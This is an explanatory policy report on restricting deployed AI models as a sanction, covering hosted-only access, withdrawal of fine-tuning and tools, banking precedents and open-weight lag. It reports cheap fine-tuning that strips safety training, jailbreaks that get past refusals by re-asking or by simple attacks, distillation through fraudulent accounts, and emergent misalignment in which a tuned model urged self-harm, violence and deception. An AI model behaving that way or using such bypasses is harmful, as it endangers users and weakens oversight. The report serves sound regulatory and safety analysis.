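# Narrowing deployment and access as an intermediate sanction on AI developers

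## Sanctions between a warning and a halt

An intermediate sanction on an AI developer is a binding restriction heavier than a warning or a fine and lighter than an order to stop development or withdraw a model. The model keeps running, but fewer people can use it, or they can use it only with fewer features or through a channel the developer can monitor. A regulator might forbid the developer to distribute copies of the model, make it switch off the model's ability to browse the web and run code, or freeze the number of customers until the developer fixes a fault. No AI developer is known to have been subject to a full series of such restrictions, each heavier than the last. Researchers have tested some of the restrictions individually, and governments tried a few in 2026. Claims about how a full series would work rest on comparison with older industries, above all banking.

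An intermediate sanction is meant to protect the public while a fault remains and to press the developer to fix it. Suppose a model's safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring that should stop it from giving harmful help) fail on questions about dangerous pathogens. Restricting the model to laboratories whose identity and purpose have been checked would reduce the danger at once. It would also cost the developer sales every week, giving it a reason to repair the safeguards quickly.

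A restriction can reduce danger without putting pressure on the developer, or the reverse. Removing a little-used feature may eliminate most of the danger but cost the developer almost nothing, so it has no reason to hurry. A freeze on new customers hurts revenue but doesn't stop existing customers from misusing the system. A regulator that wants both effects may need two restrictions.

### Sanction and precaution

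The same kind of restriction can also apply before anyone has done anything wrong. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, put the choice between preventing harm and responding to it first among seven factors that shape AI legislation. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) examines the strict form of prevention, *approval regulation*, under which a developer would need permission before training a model, releasing its weights or opening an application programming interface (API) to it. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds a copy can run and alter it. An API lets customers' own software send requests to a model. The precedents are the US agencies that certify aircraft, approve drugs and license nuclear reactors.

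In practice, a gate and a sanction differ in who has to prove what. At a gate, the developer must show that the model is safe enough, and nobody needs to show a fault. A sanction starts from a finding that the developer broke a rule or that its safeguards failed, and the regulator must be able to defend that finding. The burden passes to the developer only after that, when it must show that it has fixed the problem.

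Real cases are harder to classify as precaution or sanction. In June 2026, Combs reported a White House push for limits on the newest models (*Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire*, 2026). The same month, a US directive barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, one of which had been public for three days, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic cuts access to AI models over US 'national security' order* (2026). The directive's stated ground was national security, which puts it nearer to precaution even though it came after release. A regulator may also narrow access while still investigating. Such an interim order can protect the public, but it can hardly press a developer to fix a fault that nobody has yet established.

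### Prompt corrective action in banking

The clearest working example of graduated sanctions is prompt corrective action, the US rule that restrictions on a bank tighten as its capital falls through fixed thresholds. Capital is roughly the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or the public fund that insures them lose anything. The main measure, total risk-based capital, is capital as a percentage of the bank's assets, weighted by risk. Under *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's (OCC) rule for national banks, a bank needs 10 percent or more to be well capitalised and 8 percent or more to be adequately capitalised. Below 8 percent it is undercapitalised, and below 6 percent significantly undercapitalised. The fifth category, critically undercapitalised, uses a cruder measure and applies when tangible equity is 2 percent of total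 assets or less.

Banks must meet other capital ratios besides the main one, and failing any of them is enough to drop a bank into a lower category. *Bank Regulation* (2011), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives the example of a fast-growing bank with 9 percent total risk-based capital. The bank is undercapitalised because its leverage ratio, which compares capital with unweighted assets, is only 3.5 percent.

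Congress created the system in 1991, after a crisis that GAO's *Bank and Thrift Regulation* (1996) estimated had cost the deposit insurance funds more than $125 billion. Regulators already had strong powers but were criticized for using them too late and too gently. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) reviewed 72 banks that were struggling to meet minimum capital standards and found that in about half of them, supervision had neither raised capital nor corrected the underlying causes. The regulators had wide discretion and preferred to work informally.

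GAO told Congress that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of the 72 cases. It also reported that banks under the strongest measures were more likely to improve. Because regulators had chosen which measures each bank received, this was not an experiment, but it supported the case for limiting their discretion. GAO asked for a "tripwire system" that would tie forceful action to specific unsafe practices, but Congress tied the main tripwires to capital instead.

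The consequences are only partly automatic. According to *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022), a manual from the FDIC, the federal deposit insurer, an undercapitalised bank immediately faces limits on growth and new business, and it generally has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital. These requirements apply without an official's decision because the bank's regular financial filing counts as notice. One category further down, the law presumes that regulators will take certain steps and leaves others to their judgment. Regulators may also treat a bank as if it were one category worse because of unsafe practices, after notice and a chance of a hearing, but they cannot move it into the lowest category this way. They must generally close a bank in the lowest category within 90 days, so everyone involved knows the final sanction in advance.

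AI has no counterpart to the capital ratio. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes the thresholds now in use, which are the capability levels in developers' own safety frameworks and amounts of training computation, such as the 10<sup>25</sup> operations above which EU law presumes systemic risk. These measure how powerful a model is but do not show whether its developer has left a fault unrepaired. An automatic ladder of sanctions for AI would have to count something else, perhaps serious safeguard failures or missed repair deadlines, and nobody has shown that such a count would be reliable. GAO found that even bank capital is a late signal, because problems with assets, earnings or management typically appear before capital falls.

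### Routes to a model

A restriction works only on the routes to a model that it covers, and a popular model has many. The European Commission's (2025) examples of ways to place a general-purpose model on the EU market include software libraries, APIs, downloads, cloud services, copies on a customer's own machines, chatbots and mobile apps. Often more than one company offers the same model. *Beyond Release* (2025) compared four well-known models and found that three (DeepSeek v3, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) had APIs from both the developer and third parties. Users could fine-tune all four, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples to change its behaviour.

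| Route | What it gives the user | Restriction that closes or narrows it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | A copy to run and alter | Hosted access only: use on servers the developer controls or supervises | Copies already downloaded |
| API | Requests from the customer's own software | User cap; vetted access | Use by customers who remain |
| Consumer app | Conversation, often with extra features | User cap; removal of features | Use by people who keep accounts |
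| Cloud marketplace | The model through another company's service | The same limits, if they bind that company too | Any reseller the order misses |
| Fine-tuning service | A version with changed behaviour | Withdrawal of fine-tuning | Ordinary prompting |
| Tools | A model that can browse, run code or send messages | Withdrawal of tool access | Customer software that acts on the model's text |
| Developer's own staff | Use inside the company, with or without a release | A separate limit on internal deployment | Everything, if the order covers only outsiders |

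A user cap limits how many people or organisations may use the model, or how many may join in a given period. Vetted access limits use to those whose identity and purpose have passed a check. A staged rollout releases the model to successively larger groups, with each step depending on the results of the last. It sets the order and pace at which routes open, without closing any particular route.

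Cloud marketplaces already have the means to narrow access. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how platforms such as Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI grant access by account, project or role, with an explicit consent step on Google's service for some advanced models. The cloud provider operates these controls, so an order addressed only to the sanctioned developer would depend on the developer's contract with the provider.

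The European Commission's guidelines count internal use when it is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. A model that only helps the developer's researchers build the next model may fall outside that wording. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes the guidelines as not legally binding.

### Five kinds of risk

Which route to close depends on what could go wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on jobs. Dividing them further, into five categories, is more useful for judging restrictions on access.

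Deliberate misuse comes from a user who wants to do harm and needs help, such as a fraudster or someone trying to make a pathogen. The risk depends heavily on who has access and whether the safeguards hold. Ordinary errors at scale involve no bad intent. If a model gives the same wrong medical advice to a million people, checking their identities does nothing, but having fewer users limits the damage. Harmful autonomous action is a model doing damage through steps nobody asked for, such as deleting files or attacking a computer system while pursuing another task. Tool access matters more here than the number of users, since a single instance with wide permissions may be enough to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues classify both unreliability and loss of control as malfunctions, but the restrictions that help against one may be nearly useless against the other.

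Copying or theft of capability means that someone else acquires what the model can do, by stealing its weights or by training another model on its outputs (distillation). Restrictions on the original do not bind the copy. The fifth kind is harm from internal deployment, the developer's own use of a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, counts AI systems that improve themselves or carry out AI research autonomously among severe threats. That work could happen entirely inside a company, so a sanction that shuts out every customer might not affect it.

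Most systemic risks fall outside these five. For example, restricting one developer's model would probably have little effect on the labour market while its rivals sell comparable models.

### The 2023 toolkit of deployment corrections

The first systematic account of how to restrict a model already in use came from O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*. They argued that testing before release would miss some dangers, partly because people keep finding ways to make a released model more capable, and that developers should prepare to pull access back. They grouped the available measures into five families:

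- User-based restrictions block particular people or groups, or admit only those on a list.
- Access frequency limits cap the prompts or outputs in a given time, the number of end users, or the number of applications built on the model.
- Capability or feature restrictions include filtering outputs, withdrawing fine-tuning, shortening the text a model can take into account at once, and limiting its freedom to set itself new sub-goals.
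- Use case restrictions bar high-stakes applications, replace the model with narrower versions, or limit its tools.
- Shutdown ranges from taking the model off the market to destroying it.

Shutdown goes beyond an intermediate sanction, but the other four families can serve as one. Developers can combine them, for example by letting outside auditors continue to fine-tune a model while removing that ability for everyone else.

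In one of their invented scenarios, a company raises the hourly limit on prompts, which makes it practical to run software agents that used to stall a few minutes into each hour. Journalists then discover such agents running a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except a prepared list of safety-critical customers, identifies the culprits, adds tracking, and lifts the limit some months later. In a second scenario, attackers use a leaked rival model to devise prompts that defeat the company's filters. The company considers keeping its listed customers connected but decides that the attackers could break into their accounts, so it withdraws the model completely. Neither scenario is evidence that a measure works, though the second suggests how quickly a partial restriction can become inadequate.

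O'Brien and colleagues wrote for developers acting by choice. They acknowledged that a developer might choose not to restrict a model because doing so can damage the company's reputation, expose it to legal claims and send customers to less careful competitors. They suggested that governments could require response plans, as they do for nuclear and chemical plants, and punish companies that fail to comply. A company required to have a plan would still decide when to act and which restriction to use.

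If banking is a fair guide, a regulator's order changes how lost sales affect a developer. They discourage it from restricting its own service voluntarily, but under an order they give it a reason to fix the problem. A developer can throttle its own service on a suspicion drawn from its logs, while a regulator needs stronger evidence that it can defend, wording precise enough for an inspector to check, and some way to see what happens on the developer's servers. The regulator also has to write exemptions for hospitals or emergency services, which a developer could arrange by telephone.

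In the prompts scenario the company decides when normal service resumes, but under an order the regulator decides. Without a stated test for lifting the restriction, the developer cannot know what repair will satisfy the regulator. Banks have the capital restoration plan for this purpose. In the toolkit, "automatic" mostly describes software that blocks an output or a user before a person could react, while in prompt corrective action it describes a legal consequence that follows without an official's decision. A sanction could be automatic in either sense or both.

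The Frontier Model Forum lists user verification, tiered access, staged deployment and limits on a model's permissions among common practices, so an order would often make compulsory what some developers already do voluntarily. But an order cannot remove a limit of the toolkit by O'Brien and colleagues, which covers models whose developer, or another party upstream, still controls access. They wrote that the restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for models with openly released weights.

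## Limiting a model to access through the developer's own servers

A hosted-access order bars a developer from distributing a model's weights but lets customers use the model through the developer's servers. The ban on distribution keeps most other restrictions enforceable.

The idea began as advice to developers, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* credits it to two earlier writers. Solaiman described release as a gradient from fully closed systems through staged release, hosted access and downloadable weights to full openness, with the developer giving up control as openness increases. Shevlane proposed *structured access*, in which the developer offers a model's abilities through a controlled interface so that it can enforce rules of use, watch for breaches and revoke access. Both left the choice to the developer, whereas a hosted-access order would let a regulator rule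 out downloadable weights and full openness.

### A hosted request, step by step

When a customer's software sends a request to a hosted model, the request includes a key tied to the customer's account. The developer therefore knows which customer sent the request and can slow it down or refuse it, as it does when it has suspended the account. *Beyond Training*, which drew on four large providers' documentation as of May 2026, reports that Anthropic allowed customers on its lowest tier 50 requests a minute and those on its fourth tier 4,000.

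A filter may screen the prompt before it reaches the model. Amazon sells a filter that customers configure, Google lets customers set thresholds for four categories of harm, and Anthropic runs its own checks on its servers. OpenAI offers a free moderation service, but the customer's software has to call it. An order that said only "keep the filters on" would therefore require different things of each company.

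After the model produces an answer, a filter can check it and block it. Because the model runs on machines the developer controls, the developer can also replace it with a repaired version, and every customer gets the repair whether they want it or not.

Finally, the provider keeps a record of how the model is used. OpenAI holds its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, though approved customers can opt out of having their content stored. Google's standard period is 90 days, with 60 for certain advanced models. An investigator who arrives four months after an incident might find nothing, so a regulator that wanted evidence would have to order longer retention, which would reduce privacy. *Beyond Training* describes the monitoring of individual queries as legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting.

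If the developer finds misuse in the log, it can throttle, suspend or close the account. As a last resort, it can retire the model for everyone.

Someone who downloads the weights skips all of this. There is no account, filter or log, and the developer cannot patch the copy. The main safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which is easy to remove. According to *MAIAM*, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), for under $200 of computing. Often an attacker doesn't even need to remove the training. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of two open-weight models in mid-2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past this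 by asking again a few times.

### Which hosted controls already work

*Beyond Training* rates 20 controls on hosted models and finds that commercial providers already use the technology behind 15 of them, including account identification, usage limits, output filters and suspension. The rating covers only whether the technology is in commercial use, so a control can rate well and still fall short of what an inspector would need. A second rater checked seven of the 20 ratings, agreed exactly on five and was one step more cautious on the other two.

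Of the five controls that providers do not yet offer, three would let an outsider verify what a server is doing. One is hardware attestation, in which a sealed area of the machine certifies exactly which model produced an answer. The hardware exists, but none of the four providers has connected it to its model service, and *Beyond Training* estimates that this is two or three years away. It estimates five to ten years for the other two, which are a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular output and a certificate attached to every output. The remaining two controls are logs of which parts of a model handled a request, and energy monitoring for each request.

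These gaps matter more for a sanction than for ordinary regulation, because a developer under sanction may run its own servers, loses money for as long as the order lasts, and knows its systems better than any inspector. *Beyond Training* also assessed the 20 controls on the assumption that the company running the servers was evading them. It rated nine adequate against such a company with few resources, two against one with moderate resources, and none against a state. Until attestation is available, a regulator would probably need its own staff or an independent auditor inside the company, because it would otherwise have to trust the developer's usage figures and test results.

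### Before and after the weights are public

An order can keep weights private only if it arrives before the developer publishes them. In the summer of 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking skills, but held back the weights. Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that the company was completing safety work. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, vetted security partners evaluated the model for two weeks, and Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. During those two weeks, an authority with power over Z.ai could have ordered the company to keep GLM-5.3 on its own servers.

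AISI describes the developer's options as "lost permanently" once other people hold copies of the model. People fine-tune these copies, merge them with other models, compress them to run on cheaper machines and upload the results, so there is soon no single model to recall. *MAIAM* adds that a safety test of the original model reveals little about the modified versions.

After a model has been published, a regulator can still forbid the developer to publish the next version. The published copies would then get no further improvements from the developer, though other people may improve them. The regulator can also make the developer take down its download page and stop hosting the model, and it can tell cloud companies in its jurisdiction to stop hosting it too. This would probably stop people who only try the easiest way to get the model, but a determined attacker would get it elsewhere.

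Ending official hosting of a model whose weights are already public could backfire. The official service may be the only version with filters and logs, and its customers may move to copies that have neither. It might be better to order the developer to keep the hosted version running with stronger safeguards and to withhold the next set of weights.

A developer that expects an order has a reason to publish the model's weights before it is issued. If the regulator waits until it has proved a fault, it may have nothing left to restrict. This is an argument for a short interim order during the investigation.

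The restriction puts uneven pressure on developers to fix faults. It would not affect companies that weren't going to publish their weights, as is the case for Anthropic and OpenAI with their strongest models. It would affect Amazon, Moonshot and Z.ai, which do publish weights, but a US regulator has little power over Moonshot and Z.ai because they are Chinese. American policy has also mostly left open weights alone. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) records that Washington debated a ban and decided against it. The White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models for cyber risk does not cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

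The restriction also burdens people who have done no harm. AISI notes that open weights let an organisation run a model without sending data to anyone, and build on a model that no provider can change or retire. Some safety research also needs the weights. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, to help defend itself during a security breach. A hosted-only order against one faulty model would burden these users much less than a general ban, since they could switch to another open model. However, people who wanted to misuse the faulty model could also switch.

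### What hosting does about each risk

Hosted access helps most against deliberate misuse, because the filters and monitoring stay in place. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to attack GLM-5.3's safeguards and got past them between 64 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the test. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. However, Anthropic was testing a competitor's model, and the models differed in more than hosting, since Anthropic thought GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, had put little effort into safeguards. The result is good evidence that a hosted model can have strong protection, but not that hosting ensures it, because a careless developer can host a model with hardly any safeguards.

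Hosting does not stop jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards, but it lets the developer find the attack in its logs and fix the weakness. The developer cannot do this for a downloaded copy. How much this helps depends on the attacker's resources. *Beyond Training* rates 13 of its 20 controls adequate against a user with few resources, six against one with moderate resources and three against one with the resources of a state. If the original fault was a weak filter, an order to keep the model hosted leaves the same users with access through the same filter, so the regulator would also need to order a repair.

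Hosting does little to prevent ordinary errors such as wrong medical advice, although once the developer has a correction, it can apply it for every user at once. The developer can also cut off a model that has begun taking harmful autonomous action, such as deleting files, if somebody notices in time. The restriction does not limit the developer's own use of the model, and a thief could still steal the weights from its servers.

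### Copying a model through its answers

Keeping a model's weights private does not stop rivals from training their own models on its answers. Developers routinely use this technique, called distillation, to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. By Anthropic's count, they generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of the company's terms of service and regional restrictions.

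The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. At 50 requests a minute, the limit on Anthropic's lowest tier, an account could complete that many within 15 minutes. Per-account limits would therefore have done little to stop the campaigns unless Anthropic could also tell which accounts belonged together.

VPNCentral's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges* attributes 13 million exchanges to MiniMax's campaign, 3.4 million to Moonshot's and a little over 150,000 to DeepSeek's. Proxy services resold access to get around the ban on use from China, somewhat as brokers bring outside deposits to a bank. The accounts mixed legitimate requests with the copying. MiniMax redirected almost half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

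*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* lists countermeasures including behavioural fingerprinting, classifiers that flag suspicious traffic, stricter account checks and information sharing with other laboratories. Anthropic is also changing its products, API and models to make copying harder. According to VPNCentral, it traced the distillation campaigns partly through internet addresses and payment patterns. A developer has such evidence only because it hosts the model, so hosted access helps it detect distillation even though it also allows it.

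The number of exchanges does not show how much the laboratories gained. Moonshot went on to publish the leading open-weight model of late 2026, but it is unclear how much of that model's ability came from Claude. Even so, a regulator that orders hosted access would be wise to also require the developer to detect and block distillation. Otherwise the abilities the regulator wanted to contain could reappear in an open-weight model that it cannot control and that lacks the original's safeguards.

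### How much time the restriction buys

Even if nobody distils the restricted model, other developers will eventually publish one that is equally capable. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that access controls fail once capable models are widely available, because restricting one deployment does little to reduce misuse across the whole system. If they are right, hosted access only delays misuse until an open-weight model catches up. The length of that delay depends on what one measures.

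*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides the most recent figures. It measures the time from the first day a publicly available closed model matched an open-weight model's score to the day the open-weight model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows every day until the next open release. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, in which case the true lag is longer.

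Other measurements mostly give longer lags. *Open-weight models*, in which the research organisation Epoch AI lists its own findings, gives a lag of about three months for general ability in October 2025 but about seven months for a test of visual reasoning in September 2026. For hacking, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report six to seven months. AISI found four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 benchmarks, found a gap roughly twice as wide on private tests as on public ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, which may explain some of the difference.

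| Measured by | Ability | Model or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General | Average, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task completed | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
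| Mantell and Stewart | Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Visual and spatial reasoning | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, public tests | After January 2025 | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, private tests | After January 2025 | 8 to 10 months |

Hacking ability does not always lag further behind closed models than general ability does. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, was level with a closed model from December 2025 in overall ability and with one from February 2026 in hacking.

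An order restricting a model protects the public from the time the regulator issues it until an open-weight equivalent appears. Suppose the regulator takes two months from the model's release to find the fault and issue its order. If the equivalent appears three months after release, the order gives one month of protection. If it appears after twelve months, the order gives ten. An order issued after the equivalent appears gives none. If the developer needs four months from the order to repair the fault, protection ends three months before the repair is ready in the three-month case, while the twelve-month case leaves six months to spare. Speed matters more when the lag is short. Acting one month sooner doubles the protection in the three-month case but adds only a tenth in the twelve-month case.

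Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview suggests what defenders can do with a head start of a few months. In April 2026, the company announced the model, which could build complete cyberattacks autonomously, and limited access to trusted defenders. These defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 made similar abilities public, which Fasano and colleagues estimate happened about five months after the announcement. The head start may have lasted longer, because GLM-5.3 scored 160 in October on the index that Mantell and Stewart use, compared with 165 for Mythos Preview, although they caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

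Defenders need the extra months to install repairs as well as to write them. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, after the fixes were public but before users had received them. When the period ends, the substitute may also be cheap for attackers to use. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

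Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that the wrong people benefited from the time. Open-weight models close to the frontier were spreading to attackers, and Saxe expected a black market in hosted versions of them, while most defenders could not use Mythos. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports a broader complaint from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who warned when Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July that the rest of the world would not follow American rules. Saxe's point seems the stronger of the two, but it is an argument against admitting too few defenders. Hosting makes it possible to admit defenders and keep others out, and a regulator could widen the list without releasing the weights.

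The lag matters only where a substitute would do the same harm. If a fault is specific to one model, such as a tendency to delete customers' files, another company's open-weight model wouldn't reproduce it, and the order remains useful however short the lag. For general abilities, the relevant substitute may already be public. Suppose a US regulator had ordered Amazon to keep Ergo on its own servers in December 2026. By Raschka's figures, Ergo scored 323, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had been public for almost a month, scored 337. Unless Ergo had some dangerous skill that Kimi lacked, the order would not have delayed public access to dangerous abilities.

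## Withdrawing fine-tuning and tool access

Customers of a hosted model may still be able to fine-tune it, which changes how it behaves, or connect it to tools, which let it act on other systems. A regulator can order the developer to withdraw either feature. Customers who lose fine-tuning can use the model only as the developer trained and tested it, while withdrawing tools limits the model to producing text but doesn't change how it behaves.

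### What a customer submits and what the provider trains

To fine-tune a model, a customer writes a file of examples, each pairing a prompt with the desired answer. OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning* requires at least 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. The sample file in Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* teaches a chatbot to answer factual questions correctly but sarcastically. The provider then trains the model on the file. Microsoft adjusts only a small part of the model, which makes training faster and cheaper. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes training an adapter, a small add-on whose size the customer can choose.

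On these services, the tuned model stays on the provider's servers. A hosted-access order therefore still allows fine-tuning, and a regulator that wants to prohibit it has to do so explicitly.

The order also has to cover more than one kind of training. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies questions and a grader, a program or second model that scores the answers. Training then favours answers that score well. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains how customers can code their own grader. An inspector who checked only the questions could miss what the model is learning, because the grader determines that.

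### Why safeguards weaken

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), current safety training changes a model's surface behaviour but not its underlying abilities. A model that refuses questions about weapons still retains whatever it learned about them, and further training can remove the refusal.

Stanford HAI (2024), Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, described a 2023 experiment in which fine-tuning on 10 explicitly harmful examples was enough to override many of the safeguards in two models. The job cost $0.20 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The tuned model became more willing to help with requests that were nothing like the training examples, such as requests for bomb-making instructions and malicious code. The researchers concluded that the training had broadly removed the safeguards rather than taught the model new kinds of harm.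 Training on 10 to 100 examples that were not explicitly harmful, and that moderation tools did not flag, had a similar effect.

Those models are now old, but the result still casts doubt on the simple precaution of allowing only small tuning jobs. Microsoft tells customers that 10 examples are too few to change a model's answers noticeably and recommends hundreds or thousands. That may be true of teaching a model a new task, but removing its safeguards apparently takes far fewer.

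Fine-tuning on ordinary business data can also weaken safeguards. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, cite a finding by Rim and colleagues that fine-tuning on harmless data raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51 percent in one common type of model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 saved versions of two models tuned on two datasets, and found that tuning lowered safety and made safety test results less consistent. This inconsistency is a problem for regulators, who need repeatable results.

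### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on examples of insecure code, and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated eradicating humanity. Betley and colleagues called this effect *emergent misalignment*. A comparison model that they trained on secure code did not show it.

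The size of the effect depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein report that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time on eight questions picked afterwards because the behaviour was interesting, and 6 percent of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with larger sets of questions. GPT-4o again became worse after training on insecure code. Deception rose the most, by 23.1 percentage points, compared with 13.4 points on a new general test they had written. Open-weight models were less susceptible. Only two of 12, each with more than 200 billion weights, showed the effect in both training runs. Three others showed it in one.

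The kind of data matters as well as the size of the model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, insecure code affected Llama-3.1-70B, a closely related model of the same size, in only one of two runs. A provider that tested its models only with insecure code could therefore underestimate the danger from other data.

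Other researchers have produced emergent misalignment with data that looks harmless, such as aesthetic preferences or facts that hint at a particular persona. Domingues and colleagues built a test of 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour and applied it to eight open-weight models, each tuned on 13 datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained matching models on the same prompts with good answers. These models hardly changed, so the harm came from the answers in the training file rather than from its subject. They also found that two models could have almost the same overall rate of misalignment but misbehave in very different ways.

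Researchers disagree about the cause. Some think fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned persona already latent in the model, others think the model learns the intention its training examples imply, and others blame the training process. Until they settle this, a provider cannot be confident of recognising a dangerous training file by reading it.

Stopping training early may be a partial remedy. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the misalignment tended to appear late in training, after the model had mostly learned its task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90 percent of what the model had learned. They could not stop GPT-4o's training partway, so they used a much lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller. This removed 76.5 percent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 percent of the task performance.

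A provider could build limits like these into its service, and a regulator could order it to. Microsoft currently lets customers set the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Limits would help customers who train for too long without meaning harm. They would probably do much less against someone who submits harmful examples on purpose, because so few were enough in the Stanford experiment.

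### Who still offers fine-tuning

Some providers are already closing their fine-tuning services without being ordered to. OpenAI is closing its self-serve platform in stages. It stopped accepting new fine-tuning jobs on 7 May 2026 from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on 2 July from those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. It will stop accepting them from the remaining customers on 6 January 2027. Existing tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. It will retire GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, two of the three models its guide lists as tunable, on 14 January 2027, eight days after new jobs end.

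Customers can still fine-tune some OpenAI models through Microsoft. Its Foundry platform lists GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini for fine-tuning, and offers GPT-5 by invitation only. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a February post on Microsoft's blog, said that current customers could keep training those two models and that hundreds of customers had used tuned versions of them. Microsoft also offers fine-tuning for open-weight models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-32B.

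Amazon's cloud company, AWS, used to let customers fine-tune Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, the only Claude model listed in *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* rules out new tuning jobs once a model reaches "Legacy" status, which Claude 3 Haiku did in March 2026. In September, AWS retired it in the only region where customers could tune it. By the end of that month, the Llama models on the list had also become Legacy or been retired, leaving only Amazon's own models open to new jobs. Google Cloud offers tuning of Gemini models and recommends at least 100 to 500 examples.

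An order addressed only to OpenAI might therefore miss Microsoft's service. It might also have little to withdraw at OpenAI, whose guide lists no models newer than the GPT-4.1 family for fine-tuning, although the company now recommends GPT-6 models as replacements for its older ones. If customers already cannot fine-tune a developer's strongest model, withdrawing the feature adds no protection and does not penalize the developer. An order would matter more for a company expanding its fine-tuning service, or for a cloud provider that tunes strong open-weight models.

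OpenAI's timetable shows that a provider can withdraw fine-tuning in steps, with notice. OpenAI turned away new customers first and is leaving existing tuned models until last. If the fault is in those models, a regulator would have to deal with them first, so its order should specify whether it stops new training, the use of models already trained, or both.

### Narrower orders

A regulator could limit fine-tuning to approved customers instead of ending it. Microsoft's invitation-only access to GPT-5 shows that a provider can run such a scheme. Approval makes it harder for someone with bad intentions to gain access, but it doesn't prevent emergent misalignment, which an honest customer can cause by accident.

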